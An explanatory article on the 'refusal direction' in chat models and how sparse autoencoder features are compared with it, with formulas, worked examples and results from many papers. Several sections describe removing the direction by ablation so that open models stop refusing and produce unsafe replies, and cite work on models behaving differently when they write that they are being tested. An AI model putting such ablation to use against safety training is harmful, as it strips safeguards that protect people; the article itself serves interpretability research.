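# Sparse autoencoder features and the refusal direction in chat models

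## Refusal, activations and sparse autoencoders

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This training also teaches it to decline some requests, such as those for help with hacking into a computer system, usually with a reply that begins with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found that in each of them one direction in the model's internal activations largely controls refusal. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too.

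A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that breaks those activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one feature for Chinese text and another for classical Chinese prose. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team suppressed the first feature and the stray Chinese disappeared.

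Even if one direction controls refusal, an SAE's list of a model's features won't necessarily include a refusal feature that points the same way. Researchers compute the refusal direction from requests they have already sorted into harmful and harmless, whereas an SAE learns from unsorted text and is not trained specifically to identify refusal. It might represent refusal with a single feature, spread it over dozens, or miss it.

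### The tokens between the request and the reply

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a chat model, a fixed format called the chat template surrounds each request. One marker opens the user's turn before the request, another closes it after the request, and a third opens the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens after the request "post-instruction tokens" and take their measurements there. Most later work on refusal also takes measurements at these tokens.

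Using activations at the post-instruction tokens makes sense because, at each token, the model can use only that token and the ones before it. Halfway through "How do I kill a Python process?" the request looks alarming, and no activation at that point can reflect the harmless ending. At the post-instruction tokens, the model has the whole request available and has not yet started its answer. The template is also the same every time, so any difference between two conversations in the activation at its last token must come from earlier text.

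The first token of a text is a bad place to measure activations because they tend to be abnormally large there. The Qwen Team filtered out these large activations when they trained their SAEs. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) likewise excluded the first token from their analysis in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### The residual stream

Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer of the model reads from and adds to. It starts as a vector that stands for the token alone. Arditi and colleagues write what happens next as

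$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from this token and the earlier ones. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then works on the vector at that one position. Both steps add their output to what is already there. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

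Here, an activation is the value of this vector at one position and one layer. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. Layers only add to the vector, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A single direction could therefore carry the outcome "refuse" from the middle of the network to the end.

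The usual reason for looking for directions, rather than individual numbers in the vector, is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is present to the degree that the activation extends along that direction. Arditi and colleagues list earlier work that found directions for concepts such as truth, humour, sentiment and language. The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven for models in general, but an intervention can test it for a particular concept. If adding a direction changes the behaviour in the expected way, the model is at least using something that lies along that direction.

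A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, and a model that can discuss chemistry, Chinese poetry and tax law presumably needs more concepts than that. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, the standard proposal that networks represent far more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap.

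For example, suppose arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, represent three concepts A, B and C. If only A is active, the activation measures 1 along A's arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, so ignoring negative values correctly identifies A as the only active concept. If B and C are both active, the activation measures only 0.5 along each of their arrows, because they partly cancel. If all three are active, the arrows sum to zero and none of the concepts can be detected. Crowding therefore causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at a time. It causes even less in thousands of dimensions, which have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

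A feature's direction may overlap with the refusal direction because the two concepts are related, or only because many directions share a limited space. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is related to refusal.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

SAEs are an attempt to undo superposition. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which presents a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, define one with two equations:

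$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers into a list $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each entry is the strength of one feature. Many papers call a feature a "latent" to distinguish it from the concept it may or may not match. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and makes the rest positive. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. The terms $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are biases, which are the same for every input.

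It helps to write the result out as a sum, as Yeo and colleagues do:

$$x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. If some of what drives refusal ends up in $\varepsilon$, no search through the features will find it. The decoder bias is identical for harmful and harmless requests, so it cannot help to tell them apart.

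Training pulls in two directions. McDougall and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

or a close variant of it. The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and the second counts the active features, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily the count weighs. Designs differ in how they keep the count low. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE, the type in *Gemma Scope 2*, learns a threshold for every feature and zeroes whatever falls below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

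An SAE's dictionary width $M$ is its total number of features, and its L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The Qwen Team released SAEs for Qwen3-8B with a width of about 65,000, 16 times the length of the activation, and an L0 of 50 or 100. With an L0 of 50, fewer than one feature in a thousand is active on an average token.

They also trained a separate SAE for every layer, as is common practice. Qwen3-8B therefore has 36 lists of features, with over two million entries in total at a single L0 setting, and neighbouring layers may well contain near-copies of the same feature. He et al. point out that a wider dictionary encourages feature splitting, where one broad feature is replaced by several narrower ones. A narrow SAE could therefore have one refusal feature where a wide SAE for the same layer has several.

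Features have no labels after training. To label one, researchers typically gather the passages on which it is most active and have another language model summarise what they share. A "refusal" label is therefore a guess about when the feature is active, and does not show whether the feature affects refusal. Yeo and colleagues caution that such descriptions can be unfaithful, and instead sort features by the effects of intervening on them.

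### Reading, writing and measuring an angle

Every feature has two directions. Its row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more active the feature is. Its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so the two directions start out the same but can diverge during training.

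Superposition gives a reason for the drift. Suppose that feature 1 writes along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. When only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). An encoder that read feature 1 along feature 1's decoder direction, (1, 0), would register 0.5 even though feature 1 is inactive. If it instead reads along (1, −0.58), which is tilted away from feature 2, it registers 1 when only feature 1 is active at strength 1 and almost exactly 0 when only feature 2 is.

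The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a feature writes along (1, 0). Their dot product is 3, so their cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A feature that writes along (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, because length makes no difference. One along (4, −3) is perpendicular to the refusal direction and has a similarity of 0, and one along (−3, −4) has a similarity of −1. When the similarity is 0.6, 0.6 squared, or 36%, of the refusal direction's squared length lies along the feature, and the other 64% is perpendicular to it.

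The encoder and decoder directions of feature 1 in the example above have a cosine similarity of only 0.87, so it matters which one a researcher compares with the refusal direction. The decoder direction is the more natural choice, because the refusal direction is a difference between average activations and an SAE builds activations from its decoder directions. Yeo and colleagues compare decoder directions with the refusal direction when they shortlist features for their refusal experiments.

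### Which models have public SAEs

Anyone can extract a refusal direction from an open chat model with modest means. Good SAEs are expensive to train, so in practice most researchers study the models for which somebody has already published a set. Three of the releases that cover recent models have these settings:

| Release | Models | Source of the activations | Width | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
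| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | base and chat versions | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B | base versions | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5 27B | chat version | 80,000 | 50 or 100 |
| atawfeek | Gemma 4 E4B, three layers | chat version | 65,536 | about 100 |

In October 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse and test features, listed many more SAEs, including ones for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The largest chat model among them is Llama 3.3 70B. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) published an SAE for it on behalf of the company Goodfire in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models have been promised by He and colleagues. Outside researchers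 have neither the activations nor the SAEs for closed commercial models.

The column on the source of the activations matters because refusal is mostly a product of chat training, and many public SAEs come from base models, which have not had chat training. Researchers often apply these SAEs to the chat version in the hope that they carry over. Yeo and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and checked that the SAEs still worked.

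Base-model SAEs can also fail badly on a chat model. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* (2026), an individual developer, atawfeek, tried the base-model SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B on the chat model and measured the variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. On ordinary text, the three layers scored −1008, −268 and −69. Further training on the chat model's activations raised all three above 0.8. This is one person's result from a single training run per layer, but the failure is far too large to be noise. The further-trained SAEs may still be a poor fit for refusal work, because atawfeek left the chat template's special tokens out of both the training and the test, and refusal researchers take some of their measurements at those tokens.

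Neuronpedia's list includes none of the 13 models in which Arditi and colleagues first found the refusal direction, so researchers usually have to extract the direction again in a newer model to compare it with public SAE features.

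## How the refusal direction is found and tested

Before looking for a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues searched for a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal, according to their April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests set off the same internal signal, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them. The full paper followed in June 2024 and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later that year.

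Adding a direction to change a model's behaviour was already a familiar idea. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had added a "harmfulness" direction to the chat model Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. The main contributions of the 2024 work were the opposite test, removing a direction to see whether the model still refuses, and a demonstration that both tests work on many models.

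### Averaging two sets of prompts

The method starts from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, with another 32 of each kind held back for validation. The harmful ones come from public collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. The researchers run the model on every request and record the activation at each layer $l$ and each post-instruction token $i$. They then subtract one average from the other:

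$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for request $t$, and $D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two sets. The result, $r_i^{(l)}$, is the difference in means.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (5, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference in means is (4, 0). The second number varies within each group, but its average is the same in both, so the subtraction cancels it.

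The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the harmful and harmless requests, including differences unrelated to refusal. If all the harmful requests were commands and all the harmless ones were questions, the vector would partly represent that grammatical difference. The model also recognises the harmful requests as harmful in addition to refusing them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, the difference in means may mix the two.

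Each pairing of a layer with a post-instruction token gives one candidate vector, so a model with 36 layers and five such tokens has 180 candidates. Many of them may separate the two sets of requests without affecting the reply, because a model can represent a difference that it never uses. Arditi and colleagues therefore test the candidates on the validation prompts and call the one that best controls refusal there the model's refusal direction.

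The candidate that scores best out of 180 on a few dozen prompts may have done so by chance, so the final tests use different prompts. In the April post, the researchers chose each direction only by the effect of removing it, and adding the same direction still caused refusals, which is further evidence that the choice was not just luck.

The direction also depends little on exactly which prompts go into the averages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tests this by repeatedly resampling prompts from the same pool (bootstrapping) and recomputing the direction each time. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, the resampled directions had cosine similarities above 0.9, except in the early to middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3 models, where the similarities were between 0.7 and 0.8. A different kind of harmful request might still give a different direction, since bootstrapping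 only resamples the existing prompts.

Researchers still use the method with few changes. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, applies it to 450 requests of each kind.

### Removing the direction and adding it

To remove, or ablate, a direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Take the direction (3, 4) from the earlier example, which becomes (0.6, 0.8) at length 1, and an activation of (5, 5). The activation extends 7 units along the direction, so the part to subtract is (4.2, 5.6). What remains is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

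Ablation sets every activation's component along the direction to zero, for harmful and harmless requests alike, so later layers cannot use the direction to tell the two apart. Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction throughout the network because a later layer could otherwise write it back. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals must have depended on something along that direction.

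Addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal. The researchers give the model a harmless request and raise its activations along the direction to about the level that harmful requests normally reach. Because nothing in the request calls for a refusal, any refusal must come from the added vector.

If a direction passes both tests, we can reasonably say that it mediates refusal, meaning that harmful requests lead to refusal at least partly through it. A direction that represented harm but that the model didn't use to refuse would fail both tests. Intervening can therefore distinguish these two cases, while measuring where the harmful and harmless activations lie cannot.

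Any intervention can also change behaviour just by disrupting the model. Adding a long enough vector may push the activations to values they don't normally take, and the model may then produce odd replies unrelated to refusal. The usual control is to add random vectors. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) includes this control and attributes the rise in refusals to the particular direction rather than to the disruption.

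The comparable check for ablation is whether the model keeps its other abilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its score on moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75).

### What counts as a refusal

Arditi and colleagues score each reply in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, classifies the reply as safe, and 0 otherwise.

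Phrase matching takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it checks only the wording of a reply. It misses refusals in unfamiliar words, counts a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal, and counts gibberish as compliance. It also cannot distinguish unwillingness from inability, since "I can't help with that, I don't know how" contains the same phrase as a refusal.

A high safety score does not mean that the model refused, because gibberish, a change of subject, and an answer too vague to be of use also count as safe. The score is nearly useless on harmless requests, where the reply is safe whether the model helps or declines, so only the refusal score can measure the effect of adding the direction.

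The two scores are most useful together. If ablation damaged a model so badly that it produced only nonsense, its refusal score would fall but its safety score would stay high. If both scores fall, the model has stopped using refusal phrases and is producing harmful content, which is much better evidence that ablation removed refusal itself.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studied a DeepSeek model that reasons at length before it answers. It found phrase matching less reliable for such models and used the safety score instead.

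### The results in 13 models

The 13 models come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To test ablation, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. In every model, removing one direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe replies to requests they had previously declined. The result showed that the safety training of open models is fragile.

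Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for five books on machine learning, it replied that a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful". When they asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive. In both cases, the model made up a reason why the request was harmful instead of only reciting a refusal phrase. These replies are at least as consistent with the direction representing harm as with it representing the decision to refuse.

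Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, repeated both tests and reported exact figures for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One is the base model. Another is a version that the Allen Institute for AI trained from it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example conversations. The last is Instruct, Meta's own finished chat model. Du and colleagues extracted a direction from each version and also tried the directions in one another's models, scoring 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts by refusal phrases at the start of the reply:

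| Model | Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | none | 21% | 1% |
| Base | its own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | none | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | its own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | from the base model | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | none | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | from the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
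| Instruct | from the base model | 95% | 8% |

The Instruct model reproduces the 2024 result almost perfectly. Removing its refusal direction lowers its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%, and adding the direction makes it refuse every harmless request.

The SFT model fits the 2024 result less well. It passes the addition test just as well, but it still refuses 79% of harmful requests after its own refusal direction is ablated. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of chat training. Ablation reduced refusal much less in the SFT version than in the later ones, although the refusal directions of all the versions were closely aligned. The comparison shows that a chat model can refuse reliably without depending heavily on the direction this method finds. It cannot show which difference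 between the training stages is responsible, because they differ in several ways at once.

### Three meanings of "a single direction"

The title of the 2024 paper can be read as any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that changing one direction is enough to change whether the model refuses. A stronger claim is that only one direction has this effect. The strongest is that the model stores refusal along one direction, so the direction found by averaging is the one the model uses.

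The two tests directly support the weakest claim in all 13 models. This is still a substantial finding, because refusal could have depended on thousands of small contributions scattered through the network, none mattering much alone. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote that he had already considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to single directions and had not expected the paper to attract much attention.

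The method stops once it has found one good direction, and neither test shows whether others would work too. In Du and colleagues' results, the base model's direction has a very low cosine similarity with the SFT model's, yet adding either one to the SFT model makes it refuse most harmless requests (85% and 100%). So two nearly perpendicular directions can both produce refusals in the same model, at least as measured by refusal phrases. They differ under ablation, since removing the base model's direction has no effect on the SFT model. Later work has found further directions that affect refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports four to six that each induce refusal when added, in models specially trained for this purpose.

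A direction can pass both tests even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a model might have activations made of two numbers and refuse if either number exceeds 2. Harmless requests give (1, 1), requests about weapons give (4, 1), and requests about fraud give (1, 4). With equally many weapons and fraud requests, the harmful average is (2.5, 2.5), so the difference in means is (1.5, 1.5), which points along the diagonal.

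Removing the diagonal turns (4, 1) into (1.5, −1.5) and (1, 4) into (−1.5, 1.5). No number now exceeds 2, so the model stops refusing. Adding the difference in means to a harmless request gives (2.5, 2.5), and the model refuses. The diagonal therefore passes both tests, although this model has two separate triggers and never computes a value along the diagonal.

There is some evidence that real activations are not arranged like this. In the April post, Arditi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the imaginary model, weapons requests and fraud requests would form two separate clusters. In the real models, only the first component separated harmful from harmless requests, and from a certain layer onwards it coincided with the difference in means. The researchers took this as strong evidence that models represent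 refusal in one dimension.

That conclusion goes further than the plots support. They show how harmful requests differ from harmless ones, but that difference may not be what makes the model refuse. If the two groups are far apart, the direction from one to the other will be the direction of greatest variation, almost regardless of how else the activations vary. The plots could easily miss a trigger that changes the activations only slightly, and small changes can matter. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* concludes that refusal itself "lives in a low-variance channel".

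Although Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction", they make no claim about what the directions represent, and they describe their paper as an existence proof. In the post, they say a direction might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no human interpretation. They also expect that a better extraction method could find a cleaner direction.

### The direction in base models

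Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations along the refusal direction already differ between harmful and harmless requests. Chat training, which teaches a model to refuse reliably, may therefore have connected refusal to a distinction that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

Base models also refuse more often than would be expected from their training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. The models refused 48% of them on average, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. In two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse more. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a refusal mechanism the base models already had.

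One possible explanation is that both models were trained on web pages containing ChatGPT's refusals. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and ablation did not stop them. When its own refusal direction was added, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not help. Phrase matching counts such replies as refusals, so the 48% figure probably overstates how often base models decline because a request is harmful.

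Other evidence suggests that chat training changes the direction a great deal. In Du and colleagues' experiments, removing or adding the base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared the corresponding direction in 13 versions of a base model, saved late in its training, with the later chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. The paper concludes that refusal is "a post-training construction", where post-training means chat training and any other training that follows the base model.

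These findings conflict less than they seem to because they come from different measurements. Arditi and colleagues measured base-model activations along the refusal direction. The later studies computed a new difference in means in the base model and tested whether it points the same way as the refusal direction.

Suppose a base model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart, and the line between them has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the chat model's refusal direction. The averages are then 1.5 units apart along the refusal direction. If the activations within each group vary by only about 0.3 units along that direction, the two groups hardly overlap, so the direction separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model even though most of the difference between the averages lies in other directions.

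On this account, a base model carries a small part of the distinction along the direction that will later control refusal, and chat training makes the model act on it. That would explain why Kissane and colleagues could use a chat model's direction to control refusal in two base models, while Du and colleagues had little success using a base model's direction in chat models. If so, SAEs trained on base models may have learned features for harmful content but none for the direction that controls refusal in the chat model.

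## How a feature is compared with the refusal direction

Researchers use five main measures to check whether an SAE has learned anything like the refusal direction. In the table, $r$ is the refusal direction, computed as the difference in means and not scaled to length 1. Feature $i$ has decoder direction $d_i$, encoder direction $e_i$ and activation $f_i$. Bars over $f_i$ mark averages over harmful or harmless requests.

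| Measure | Formula | What it needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder cosine | $\cos(d_i, r)$ | $r$ and the SAE's weights | one number per feature |
| Encoder cosine | $\cos(e_i, r)$ | $r$ and the SAE's weights | one number per feature |
| Activation difference | $\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$ | feature activations on both sets of requests | one number per feature |
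| Reconstruction cosine | $\cos(r, r_{\text{SAE}})$ | $r$ and the same direction computed from the SAE's reconstructions | one number per SAE |
| Regression error | $\min_c \lVert r - \sum_i c_i d_i\rVert^2 / \lVert r\rVert^2$ | $r$ and $k$ chosen decoder directions | one number for each $k$ |

A feature that ranks near the top on one measure can rank far down on another. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ranked the 32,768 features of an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B by decoder alignment, by activation difference, and by how active they became when the SAE encoded the direction itself. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three lists. The model in that study was refusing questions it could not answer rather than harmful requests, but the measures work the same way.

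### Decoder and encoder cosines

The decoder cosine takes very little compute, since one matrix multiplication gives it for every feature in the dictionary. But it depends only on the SAE's weights and $r$, so it cannot show whether a feature is ever active on a harmful request.

It also misses indirect effects. Suppose a feature writes perpendicular to $r$, and an MLP two layers later reads that feature and writes along $r$. The feature then causes refusal even though its decoder cosine is 0. (A gradient, which estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the reply, can pick up such effects.)

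Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied neurons rather than SAE features. They selected the neurons whose activity changes most when the reasoning model QwQ-32B writes that it is being tested. As a group, these neurons' output vectors were unusually well aligned with the refusal direction, and suppressing the neurons made the model refuse less. When the researchers suppressed the neurons but preserved their output along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back, so direct overlap with that direction explained only about half of the effect.

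The encoder cosine shows what a feature responds to. For feature $i$, the encoder computes $e_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_i$ is its bias, and then applies the function $\sigma$. The average of $e_i \cdot x + b_i$ over harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones is $e_i \cdot r$, because the bias cancels.

The two cosines can be very different. In the earlier example of superposition, feature 1 had the decoder direction (1, 0) and the encoder direction (1, −0.58), which kept it from responding to feature 2, whose decoder direction was (0.5, 0.87). If the refusal direction is (0.5, 0.87), feature 1 has a decoder cosine of 0.5 and an encoder cosine of almost 0. The encoder cosine is the better guide here, because harmful requests don't activate feature 1.

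However, a feature's input can differ between harmless and harmful requests without the feature becoming active. For example, if the threshold is 10, a feature whose input is 2 on harmless requests and 6 on harmful ones is inactive on both.

Treating the refusal direction as an activation and feeding it into the SAE to see which features become active is misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a direction for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The result mostly reflected the encoder's biases. The most active feature reached 95 when they fed in the direction and 89 when they fed in a vector of zeros, and four of the top five features were the same in both cases.

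Ordinary activations contain a large constant part, which the autoencoder's biases offset. The refusal direction is one average activation minus another, so the constant part cancels and the biases have nothing to offset. Lengthening the direction does not restore the constant part.

A second problem is that an SAE cannot give a feature a negative activation. About half of the features active on either set of prompts (51.2%) were more active on the negative examples, so they should count negatively towards the direction, but the SAE sets them to 0. It can also activate the wrong feature. One feature that should have counted negatively had a cosine of −0.82 with another, and the other appeared to be part of the direction although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations for each set of prompts first and then subtracting, which gives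 the activation difference.

### From activation differences to a direction

To compute the activation difference $\Delta_i$, researchers run both sets of requests through the model and the SAE, average each feature's activation over each set, and subtract one average from the other. This calculation does not use $r$. Like the difference in means, the result reflects every systematic difference between the two sets, so if the harmful requests are longer, a feature for long requests will score well.

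The average also doesn't show how often a feature is active. A feature that reaches 100 on 5% of harmful requests has the same average as one that reaches 5 on all of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares firing rates, the share of requests on which a feature is active at all, between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. If neither feature is active on harmless requests, the first scores 0.05 and the second scores 1. But firing rates ignore how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is always active, at 1 on harmless requests and 50 on harmful ones, scores 0.

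Activation differences are comparable between features only if all the decoder directions have the same length. Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves $\Delta_i$. The usual fix is to scale every decoder direction to length 1 and multiply each feature's activation by its direction's original length.

Together, the activation differences determine the refusal direction that we would get from the SAE's reconstructions. To see this, replace each activation $x$ by its reconstruction $W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$ and compute the difference in means:

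$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{SAE}} &= \left(W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar f^{\,\text{harmful}} + b_{\text{dec}}\right) - \left(W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar f^{\,\text{harmless}} + b_{\text{dec}}\right) \\
&= W_{\text{dec}}\left(\bar f^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the decoder is linear apart from its bias, so decoding each activation and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then decoding. The bias is in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The encoder's $\sigma$ is not linear, so researchers have to encode every activation separately before they average.

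Each activation is its reconstruction plus an error $\varepsilon$, so the true direction is

$$r = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar\varepsilon^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)$$

If we take the dot product of both sides with $r$ and divide by $\lVert r\rVert^2$, the left side becomes 1 and the right side becomes a sum of shares, one for each feature and one for the error. Feature $i$ has the share $\Delta_i\,(d_i \cdot r)/\lVert r\rVert^2$. A feature therefore has a nonzero share only if its decoder direction overlaps with $r$ and its average activation differs between the two sets of requests.

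Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated such shares in *EmoRSS* when they studied why emotional wording makes models refuse more harmless requests. They compared calm and distressed versions of the same requests and measured how far the distressed wording moved the activations along the refusal direction. The 32 features with the largest decoder cosines, ignoring sign, accounted for 30.2% of the movement in Llama 3.1 8B and 59.0% in Qwen3-8B. The rest came from less aligned features or from the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct.

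### A worked example

Suppose that the refusal direction is $r = (1, 0, 0)$ and that an SAE has three features, with these average activations:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Decoder cosine | Harmful average | Harmless average | Share of $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

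Features 1 and 2 are each about 37 degrees away from the refusal direction. Their sum, (1.6, 0, 0), points exactly along that direction, and multiplying it by 0.625 gives (1, 0, 0). Feature 3 has the highest cosine, but it is equally active on harmful and harmless requests, so it contributes nothing to the difference between them.

A researcher who ranked features only by decoder cosine would pick feature 3. It could still be useful for steering, because raising its activation by hand would push the model's activations almost directly along $r$. The decoder cosine shows what a feature writes when it is active, and the activation difference shows whether harmful requests make it more active.

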